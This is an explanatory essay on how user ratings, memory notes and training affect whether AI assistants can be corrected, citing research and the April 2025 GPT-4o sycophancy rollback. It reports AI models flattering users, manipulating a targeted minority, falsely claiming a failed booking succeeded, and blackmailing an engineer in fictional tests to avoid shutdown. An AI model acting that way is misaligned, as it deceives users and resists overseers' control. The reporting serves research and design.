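Suppose our former vegetarian gives a lentil recipe a thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, is one of the fuller published accounts of what a company can do with such a rating. It uses the heart reactions that people gave to answers from the Meta AI chatbot.

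The click first becomes a label in a dataset. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so the team added more answers with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. A thumbs-down would have been labeled 0, the same as no reaction.

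The dataset then trains a reward model, which is a model that predicts ratings. If *s* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability of a heart, training minimizes

$$-\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which pushes *p* up for answers that got hearts and down for the rest. Next, the chatbot writes four answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the best-scoring answers more likely. Other reward models score helpfulness and safety, so hearts don't decide everything. Finally, the company tries the new model on some of its users and decides whether to release it.

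Han and colleagues compared three versions that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In one high-scoring answer, the model replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Nobody had asked for this, and no individual user who left a heart could have predicted it.

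The former vegetarian can't predict the effect of her thumbs-down either. The label doesn't record what was wrong with the recipe, which could have been the lentils, the length or the tone, and people who love lentils are rating similar answers. If thousands of users give a thumbs-down when an assistant ignores what they have just told it, the next model may get better at following corrections in general, but it won't learn from her rating that she eats meat.

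A user couldn't detect the effect of her rating afterward, because she would need a second model trained without it for comparison. Even Meta needed a million prompts for each version to detect the effect of all the ratings together, and the 9.7% increase in hearts still had a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 19%. At 20 answers a day, one person would need 137 years to collect a million. Meta can at least forecast the combined effect, because the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

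A company may also decide not to use some of the ratings it collects. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's user-made AI characters. They trained models to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and other reactions. In the end they used only two of these predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

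Nie and colleagues considered ratings too easy to game to use more directly. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so a model trained on ratings would learn to ask fewer of these questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

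Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because feedback can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the results of its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a poor check on a model that has just learned to get thumbs-ups.

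By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was possible because OpenAI still had the old model. The rollback removed the whole update, presumably including the parts that worked, because no one could remove only the ratings that had caused the problem.

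OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and give testers' impressions more weight. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI published both posts within days of the rollback, so they are evidence of what it planned, not of how well the plans worked.

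### How much to blame ratings

Later research weakens the case that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections in which people had chosen between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

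The exceptions depended on who judged the answers. When users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, which fits the earlier evidence on stored profiles.

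*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example conversations, they were already about as sycophantic as their final versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

OpenAI may still be right about GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues studied fixed research datasets, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a product's users, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Even a weak average preference for agreement can matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards, which could happen even if raters mostly don't care about agreement. It seems that ratings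 can make a model more sycophantic, but that removing them would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

### Learning whom to please

A pooled model can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful behavior. Even when those few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

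In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model began talking users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

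The users were simulated and the model is now very old, so this is evidence that such targeting is possible, not that any product does it. The two Meta studies, which used real people's reactions, report milder problems like the early goodbyes. But the 2024 experiment shows why users can't judge a pooled model by their own experience, since a user who gets good advice can't know what advice other people get from the same model.

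Williams and colleagues expected these effects to get worse if each user had a separately trained model.

### Training a model for one user

The usual way to train a model cheaply for one purpose, or one person, is a low-rank adapter. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of numbers. Instead of changing a grid *W*, the developer leaves it alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

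$$W' = W + BA.$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 16,000 numbers. Training adjusts only those 16,000, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The adapter is less flexible than retraining all of *W*, because it can only change *W* by combining eight patterns.

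The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work by supplying text to the model, so the evidence on this route comes from experiments. In the longest-running experiment covered here, *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an adapter of this kind and trained it every night on the day's work. In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt, and a "judge" decided which attempts the model should learn from. Each run lasted between two weeks and a year. Regular exams, scored out of 100, tested the model on 50 tasks it never trained on.

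Kongsilp first compared several judges, using customers who reacted plainly. After 14 days, the average scores were:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own opinion of its work | 27 |
| The model's own opinion after hearing the customer | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

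The models that judged themselves did well for about a week and then got worse. Five year-long runs that combined the model's own judgment with the customer's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The one year-long run that used the true outcome ended at 61.

The explicit verdicts are the closest to a user's ratings. They supplied at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, yet three of the five runs reached 54 to 61. So a model can learn a lot from a few lessons, at least if the skill is simple, as it was here. The model completed a purchase on 19% of exam tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A few corrections might therefore teach a personal assistant a simple habit, such as offering a meat dish, but this is weak evidence that they could teach it someone's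 taste.

### Telling approval from politeness

Real customers are less clear than simulated ones, so Kongsilp made the simulated customers more polite, vague and inconsistent. A separate model used their reactions to select which attempts to learn from, without data on whether each attempt had worked.

An early version mistook thanks for approval. In one case, the shopping model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it for trying and left. The reader gave this exchange the highest score, so the model trained on its own failure. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night and learned to stop buying. They fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

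The next version first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good or bad:

| Customer's reaction | Clear verdict? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Yes | The model learned from the attempt |
| "Ok, that works" | Yes | It learned from the attempt at half weight |
| "I said size 9" | Yes | It tried again, changing only the size |
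| "No, that's not what I asked" | Yes | It started again from the request |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | No | Nothing |
| "I guess that'll do", "hmm" or silence | No | Nothing |

The third row is an ordinary correction, which taught the model nothing by itself. The model learned from its second attempt only if that attempt got a good reaction. Training then also taught the model to prefer the second attempt to the first.

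The new reader mistook give-ups and polite complaints for success 1.0% of the time on reactions recorded in the earlier runs, compared with 15.8% before. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored using true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

The four good runs' scores then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Their lessons were still mostly sound, and only 2% to 10% of them were failures. But the reader was so cautious that it accepted only about two lessons a day. Training on the true outcome provided 20 or 21 a day, and its score held at 62. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline. Training on true outcomes with a limit of two lessons a day would test that, but nobody has done it. For a user, these results mean that a correction could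 work for two weeks and then fade even if nobody contradicted it.

Reading reactions well doesn't help if the customer can't see what happened. In a second benchmark, customers asked for changes to flights and orders but couldn't see the database. They sincerely thanked the assistant for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. The share of exam tasks completed by the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. A user's rating of a recipe is good evidence because she can see whether it contains chicken, but her thumbs-up for "I've cancelled your subscription" is much weaker evidence.

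Even training only on conversations that had truly succeeded had side effects in the larger model. About three-quarters of these conversations concerned airlines, and none concerned phone support. The model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its phone support score fell from 32% to 10%. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and no comparison runs without training.

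The models were very small and all the users were simulated. Kongsilp also wrote the shop's customers, and the new reader's guidelines included an example almost identical to the failure it was meant to fix. A larger model might not collapse after one bad lesson. But the two requirements he identifies, that the user gives a clear verdict and can see the result, should apply to models of any size.

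### Undoing one lesson

A saved note occupies its own line, so deleting it leaves the others alone. An adapter has no line for each correction. Every round of training can adjust all of its numbers, and the next round starts from the result. A user who regrets one correction has four imperfect options, if the company offers them:

- **Delete the adapter.** This certainly removes the correction, along with everything else the model learned about her.
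- **Restore an earlier copy.** This keeps what the model learned before the correction but loses everything since.
- **Train a new adapter without that correction.** This comes closest to deleting a note, but the company must have kept all the other lessons and be willing to pay for the training.
- **Train on the opposite correction.** This is quick, but it adds a second change with side effects of its own, and the first may still show in situations that the new training didn't cover.

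The company would also have to delete the correction from its training data. Kongsilp's system repeated recent lessons every night to stop the model from forgetting them. In the run that collapsed on the first night, the system kept repeating the bad lessons, and the score stayed at 0 for all 60 days.

### Whether related answers change too

A developer can change one fact by editing a model's weights instead of training it on examples. If the model has stored that a user lives in York, an edit could make it answer "Bristol" when asked where she lives. A good edit should also change its answer about her nearest airport, but not its answer about her date of birth.

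Researchers test this with the RippleEdits benchmark, whose facts concern public figures and places, not users. *PropMEND* (2025) explains that some of its questions cover facts that follow logically from the edit, and others cover facts that should stay the same. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits with three methods. The models answered questions about logical consequences correctly only 19% to 26% of the time. No method produced any correct answers on one type of question that combines the edited fact with another fact. The models answered questions about unaffected facts correctly 22% to 60% of the time.

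Results from 2026 are somewhat better but still poor. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in text in several passes instead of writing it word by word. When an edit had succeeded on the fact itself, one model answered questions about its logical consequences correctly 33% of the time, and another 50%. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), a study of 11,427 facts, found that an edit can also disturb facts far from its subject. This is especially hard for a user to notice, since she would have no reason to ask about an unrelated topic.

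Putting the new fact in the prompt seems to work better than changing the model's weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarizes an earlier comparison in which methods that changed the weights updated fewer than half of the related facts, and methods that used the prompt did better. Notes also fail to update some related answers, though to a lesser degree, as with the user who moved to Portland and still got suggestions for Seattle. But for a fact about one person, a note is easier to check and remove than a change to the weights, and it probably updates related answers at least as well.

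### Fixing the test and missing the problem

Training can also correct the cases it covers and little else. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to stop this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%.

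In Kutasov and colleagues' original tests, the rate of misbehavior fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on scenarios like those tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate, broader audits, so the original tests alone overstated the improvement.

A different dataset did as well on the tests with one twenty-eighth as much text. It consisted of conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the examples hardly resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best on the broader audit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small Qwen models, which carried a behavior over to new situations better when trained on the reason for it than when trained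 on examples alone. One test checked whether a model that had learned to box its final answers to math problems would also do so outside math.

This suggests that "keep it short, because I read these on my phone" may be a better training example than "keep it short", though neither study tested personal preferences. Kutasov and colleagues also wanted the lesson to generalize as widely as possible, but users often want a correction to apply more narrowly. In the earlier example of a user who wants no emojis in emails to her boss, a model that learns "she prefers a professional tone" may also remove them from messages to her friends. "My boss finds them unprofessional" is a safer reason to train on because it also indicates which messages the rule covers.

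## Designing an assistant that can be corrected

A correction can fail at any step between the user's message and the assistant's later behavior, so no single feature will make an assistant easy to correct. A designer has to consider everything from how the user finds a wrong note to what she can do when nothing else has worked. Researchers have tested some of these requirements quite carefully, but others, particularly undo and deletion, rest mostly on common sense.

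### Show the notes and their sources

An assistant should show the user every note it uses, because she can't correct a note she can't see. Each note should appear with the remark, file or email it came from, the date, and whether the user said it or the assistant inferred it. The note in the earlier example, "User is on a tight budget", would link to the old chats about student travel.

The best evidence for keeping sources comes from agents that learn from their own work. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judging model traced 52% of these failures to something in memory that the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the memory was wrong.

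The WikiTrace system links each short lesson in an agent's memory to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts with the lessons and opens the records when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, including household chores and customer service, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources.

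The sources also lowered the failure rate on tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of these failures are due to chance, since rerunning the agent without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7%. The agents with sources also had instructions to consult them, so the links alone may not explain the whole improvement.

WikiTrace stores lessons about tasks rather than facts about people, but an assistant could follow the same kind of link before acting on the note about the tight budget. The user could follow it too.

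Users need to see the notes themselves, not just be told that an answer is personalized. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and in half the conversations it tailored its arguments to the participant's background and values. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, although the recommendation and the evidence behind it were the same. Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and quality did not detectably change. A wrong note could therefore sway a user's decisions without lowering the ratings that a company might rely on to find the problem.

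### Ask about scope when it is unclear

Suppose our former vegetarian tells her assistant "no more lentils". She may mean tonight, on weeknights or ever again, and one question would settle which. If the assistant guesses instead, it may store too broad a reading and change answers that she was happy with, or store too narrow a reading and make her repeat herself.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such questions help. Its agent, PAHF, asks before acting if a request is ambiguous and its memory has no answer, and updates its memory afterward if the user objects. In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate which drink she prefers and stores "Coke". When it later brings her Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy, and the agent adds that condition. When her taste changes from tea to coffee, the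 agent learns of the change only after it makes another mistake and she objects again.

The experiments used 40 simulated users for household tasks and 20 for online shopping. Agents learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. These are the success rates:

| What the agent could do | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
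|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Ask before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learn from objections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the household agent that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its outdated notes made requests seem unambiguous, so it stopped asking. The same agent still did better than the one without memory at shopping, so outdated notes don't always hurt performance this much.

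PAHF succeeded after the change mostly because it learned from objections. Adding questions improved the household score by only half a point and the shopping score by 3.4 points. The questions were more useful at the start, when the agent knew nothing about a user and would otherwise have guessed.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user makes *T* requests, a fraction *γ* of them are ambiguous, and her preferences change *K* times. The agent asks up to *k* questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among *m* answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most proportional to

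$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, one question with four possible answers reduces the second term from 200 to 50, and a second question reduces it to 12.5. Asking about ambiguous requests doesn't reduce *K*, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. The proof also assumes that the agent fixes its memory after the first objection, which real assistants often fail to do. Even PAHF failed about 30% of the tests after the change, although its simulated users reliably pointed out its mistakes during learning.

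PAHF's questions are about what the user wants now, not how far a correction should extend, so this is indirect evidence for asking about scope. *TellOnce* is more cautious and stores no active rule if it can't tell when a correction applies. In one test, it correctly held back all 24 instructions with unclear scope. But a user who isn't told this may think the assistant ignored her, so it would be better to hold back the rule and ask her when it applies.

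### Confirm the change and keep it

Agents sometimes agree to remember something and then don't save it, so a confirmation should come from the software that changed the note, not from the model's prediction of what it will remember. For example, it might read: "Replaced 'vegetarian' with 'eats meat'. Applies to your own meals from your next chat. Your custom instruction 'Always give me vegetarian recipes' is still on." The last sentence is the most valuable because the user may have forgotten the instruction. This design is an inference from how corrections fail, and no trial has shown that it helps.

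A confirmed change can still be lost when the system rewrites its summary. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) describes an academic search tool that deals with this problem. The tool summarizes the articles a user has saved and rewrites the summary whenever she adds, removes or moves one. Every line of the summary cites its sources, and the user can edit the text. The tool stores her edits separately and reapplies them at each rewrite. An assistant could protect corrections to its memory summary in the same way.

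Momeni and Hoeber tried the tool with 18 computer science students, while another 18 wrote their own notes, in two sessions a week apart. Students with the tool corrected an average of 2.9 lines in the first session and 5.4 in the second, and their corrections of factual errors rose from 1.2 to 2.1. Saving the edits did not end the need for new ones. The tool ran on GPT-4o mini, so a newer model would probably make fewer errors. The study did not separately measure how often an edit remained after a rewrite, which would be the most useful result for someone designing a memory summary.

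### Put the current instruction first

An assistant should normally follow what the user says now over what it has stored, and what she has told it over what it has inferred from her habits. This guards against relational schema lock-in. The main exception is when the user has asked the assistant to question certain requests.

An assistant can follow an instruction once without changing what it stores. Under TellOnce, if someone who usually wants concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the agent should give a detailed answer and keep its rule about concise answers. "From now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. In the same test as the 24 unclear instructions, the system kept all 48 one-off instructions out of its lasting rules.

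The system also reminds agents that current instructions take precedence over learned rules. The researchers compared versions with and without rule selection, checking and repair, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reminder.

### Check what the assistant does

A correctly stored rule with the right priority can still run into the access–compliance gap. The researchers who measured that gap built TellOnce to narrow it. It adds software around an existing agent, without retraining the model, and works in seven steps:

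1. It reads each new message for a possible correction. If it is unsure, it treats the message as one and continues.
2. It works out what the user rejects, what she still accepts and what she wants in future, and supports its interpretation with exact quotations from her message. Earlier messages can show what "that" refers to, but they can't add requirements of their own.
3. It sets the rule's scope, conditions and exceptions. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project.
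4. It compares the new rule with the old ones, then reuses, revises, replaces or adds a rule. Exceptions stay attached to the rule they modify, and an old requirement goes only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
5. It compiles a check, which specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. A short program can check a word limit, but a model has to judge most other rules. If a rule is clear but no reliable check is possible, the agent still sees it as guidance. If a rule is ambiguous, it stays inactive and the agent never sees it.
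6. It validates the check on three to nine invented examples. A separate model labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if those labels and the check's own results all match the expected ones.
7. In later tasks, it selects the relevant rules and checks the agent's work before an action, after the agent produces a file and before the final reply. It can block an action or request a revision, up to three times for each message from the user.

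In one of the paper's examples, a programmer wants the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. The original comment says the program retries once because a proxy closes idle connections. If the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, the check fails and the software can ask for a revision. Rewording the explanation is fine. If the software has no record of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as a pass.

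### How well the checks work

The main experiment gave three simulated users different preferences. Agents worked through a series of tasks while the users corrected them, at most once per question. The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks with no further corrections. One set of tasks came from ClawArena, in which agents answer questions about a collection of files that changes over time. The other was travel planning from the MemoryArena benchmark. The comparison included Mem0 and PGMem, a memory system that links a user's traits and memories in a graph.

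The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one of the user's preferences:

| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
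| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, uptake is about 61 percentage points compared with no memory, which is excellent. But the remaining violation rate of 39.2% is still high. Even after correcting the agent, the user would find at least one of her preferences broken in about two out of five answers. The true rate may be higher, because cases the judge couldn't decide count as no violation.

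TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row, though not always by a convincing margin. Sol's three-point lead over PGMem in travel planning is small compared with the differences between simulated users. Following the rules did little harm to task scores, which stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative.

The checks accounted for only part of the improvement. On ClawArena, Sol's violation rate fell to 58.7% when it received all of the system's learned rules as ordinary text, with no checks. Showing it only the relevant rules lowered the rate to 55.5%, and checking and revising lowered it to 39.2%. So more than half of the 42-point lead over PGMem appeared before any checking, perhaps partly because PGMem retrieved just one passage for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited much less from reading the rules, which lowered its rate only to 84.7%. The checks then lowered it to 68.8%.

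Tests of the separate steps show where corrections still get lost. Of 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules, the system recognized 113, but only 105 of the resulting rules kept the user's full meaning. When 16 corrections from real logs had to fit in with existing rules, it chose both the right update and the right rule to change in 13 cases. Of 31 correctly written rules, 19 could not be checked reliably from the available evidence, and only eight ended up with a fully validated check.

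A large collection of rules is also harder to use. The system found 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task when it had 47 rules, but only 80.0% when it had 497. An assistant that someone had been correcting for years might therefore miss one relevant rule in five.

The results also call for caution because the users were simulated. When the simulation method was checked against real corrections from five AI researchers, it predicted well when a person would object, but its objections identified the person's actual preference only 66.8% of the time. The main experiment also did not include users who repeatedly changed their minds.

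### Keep versions and allow undo

An update can replace a correct note with a wrong one, and users can regret a correction. If the assistant has kept the earlier version, the user can restore it without remembering what it said. PAHF, as described, doesn't allow this, because when it merges new feedback with a similar note, the new text replaces the old. TellOnce keeps the user's supporting words with each rule and gives each complete set of rules a version. The versions are mainly there to keep the rules from changing while an agent is working, not to let users undo changes.

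Undoing one correction should leave later ones alone, but this is harder when a later correction depends on the earlier one. Suppose the former vegetarian's assistant stores "eats meat" and later "prefers chicken to beef". If she undoes the first note, the second no longer makes much sense. The assistant should point this out and let her decide whether to keep the second note. Designers have little evidence on how well users would manage such choices.

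### Delete every derived copy

If a user deletes a chat but the assistant keeps a note drawn from it, the deleted fact can return. Source links help because the software can use them to find every note that came from the deleted chat. This would be simple in WikiTrace, where each lesson comes from exactly one attempt and each attempt produces at most three lessons. But WikiTrace never deletes a lesson, so Lee and colleagues did not test this.

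A line in a memory summary may draw on dozens of chats. After one of those chats is deleted, the system should rewrite the line from the remaining chats, or remove it if they no longer support it. The system must also delete the numerical codes that memory software often stores alongside notes for searching, as well as earlier versions of the line. Otherwise, a deleted medical detail could remain in the undo history.

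Some copies may be impossible to remove immediately, such as what a model has already learned from training on the chat. The assistant should list these exceptions when it confirms the deletion. A company could use the sourdough-starter test described earlier to check that the other copies are gone.

### Offer human review when the stakes are high

Sometimes all the usual ways of correcting an assistant fail. It might keep restoring the wrong medical condition to a user's profile, or restrict its answers because it has wrongly classified the user as a child. Repeating a correction that has already failed several times is unlikely to help, and the model that made the mistake is unreliable at detecting it.

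TellOnce has an appeals process for the agent, which can dispute a failed check once per delivery. A model reviews the agent's evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the decision applies only to that unchanged output and the rule stays the same, so the process doesn't protect the user from a faulty rule.

Apart from any legal duty, it seems reasonable to offer human review when a stored claim could affect someone's health, money or access to the service. Minor food preferences don't need it. The reviewer would need to see the claim, its source, its earlier versions and some of the answers it influenced, so this requirement depends on several of the others. It remains untested whether human reviewers would correct such errors reliably.

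### Whether visible controls work

These features don't help users who can't find them or give up on them. Video recommendation systems offer some useful history, because their users have long had buttons for rejecting unwanted suggestions.

In 2022, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reported on an experiment with YouTube, using data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension gave them a "Stop Recommending" button, which secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, assigned at random. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one the person had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%. After one user removed a video about a woman who ate cookie dough for lunch, YouTube kept recommending similar videos over the next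 three months, and eventually the same one.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "Not interested". They had each automated account watch 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then try one way of getting rid of recommendations on that topic. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of them from the home page, but no method significantly reduced the ones shown beside a video.

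Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022, so a later improvement to YouTube doesn't explain the gap between 11% and 88%. The studies measured success differently, and the automated accounts were far more consistent than people. They rejected the topic repeatedly and watched nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and then watch another like it. For a designer, the 88% suggests what a control can do with ideal use, but an ordinary user who presses it once can probably expect something closer to 11%.

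Many people never press YouTube's "Not interested" button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the button existed.

TikTok's button is also easy to miss, since users have to open the Share menu or hold down on a video to find it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the button with automated accounts. In their first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the rate for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

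Fifteen longer tests covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 tests if the account had only skipped the videos, and in 5 if it had used the button. A topic counted as coming back if the account received significantly more videos on it than a matching account that was still rejecting them.

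This isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who watches cooking videos again may want more of them. An assistant faces the same ambiguity if the former vegetarian asks for a lentil recipe. She may have changed her diet again, or Priya may be coming to dinner. Her explicit statement that she eats meat should outweigh a single request, so the assistant should give her the recipe and leave the note alone. If the requests continue, it should ask whether her diet has changed.

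Instagram has a control that more closely resembles a memory summary. According to The Next Web (2026), "Your Algorithm" shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them adjust it. In June 2026, Instagram was testing ways to open it directly from the feed. That should make it easier to find, but only an audit like those of YouTube and TikTok could show how well the edits work and how long they last. Assistants could similarly put a correction button beside each personalized answer, where users are most likely to notice a mistake.

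### What these features cost

The most obvious drawback is that the user has to spend time answering questions, reading confirmations and inspecting sources, and after a while she may approve everything without reading it. An assistant could limit this by asking only when two readings of a correction would lead to noticeably different behavior. It could put small changes in a list for her to check later, but it should alert her immediately to a change to an allergy or a payment method.

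Checking also takes computing and may slow the assistant down. TellOnce uses extra model calls to interpret corrections, validate checks, select rules and judge the agent's work. The researchers did not give every system the same amount of computing, so some of TellOnce's advantage may come from using more. TellOnce also learns rules in the background, so a correction takes effect only at a later message. WikiTrace saves some computing by opening sources only when needed. In its simulated worlds, the agent opened them in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

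Keeping sources reduces privacy, because a note such as "doesn't drink alcohol" reveals much less than the conversation in which the user explained why. One compromise is to keep the sentence that supports the note and discard the rest of the chat. Another is to let the user delete the source but keep the note, marked as something she has confirmed. She should be free to choose this, even though it would make later mistakes harder to trace.

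Finally, a system that enforces corrections well will also enforce the wrong ones. In tests, TellOnce missed 15 of the 120 lasting instructions or lost part of their meaning. A missed instruction has no effect, but a distorted one could lead to a check that keeps pushing the agent toward something the user never asked for. The search tool by Momeni and Hoeber carries a similar risk, because a user's mistaken edit returns each time the summary changes.

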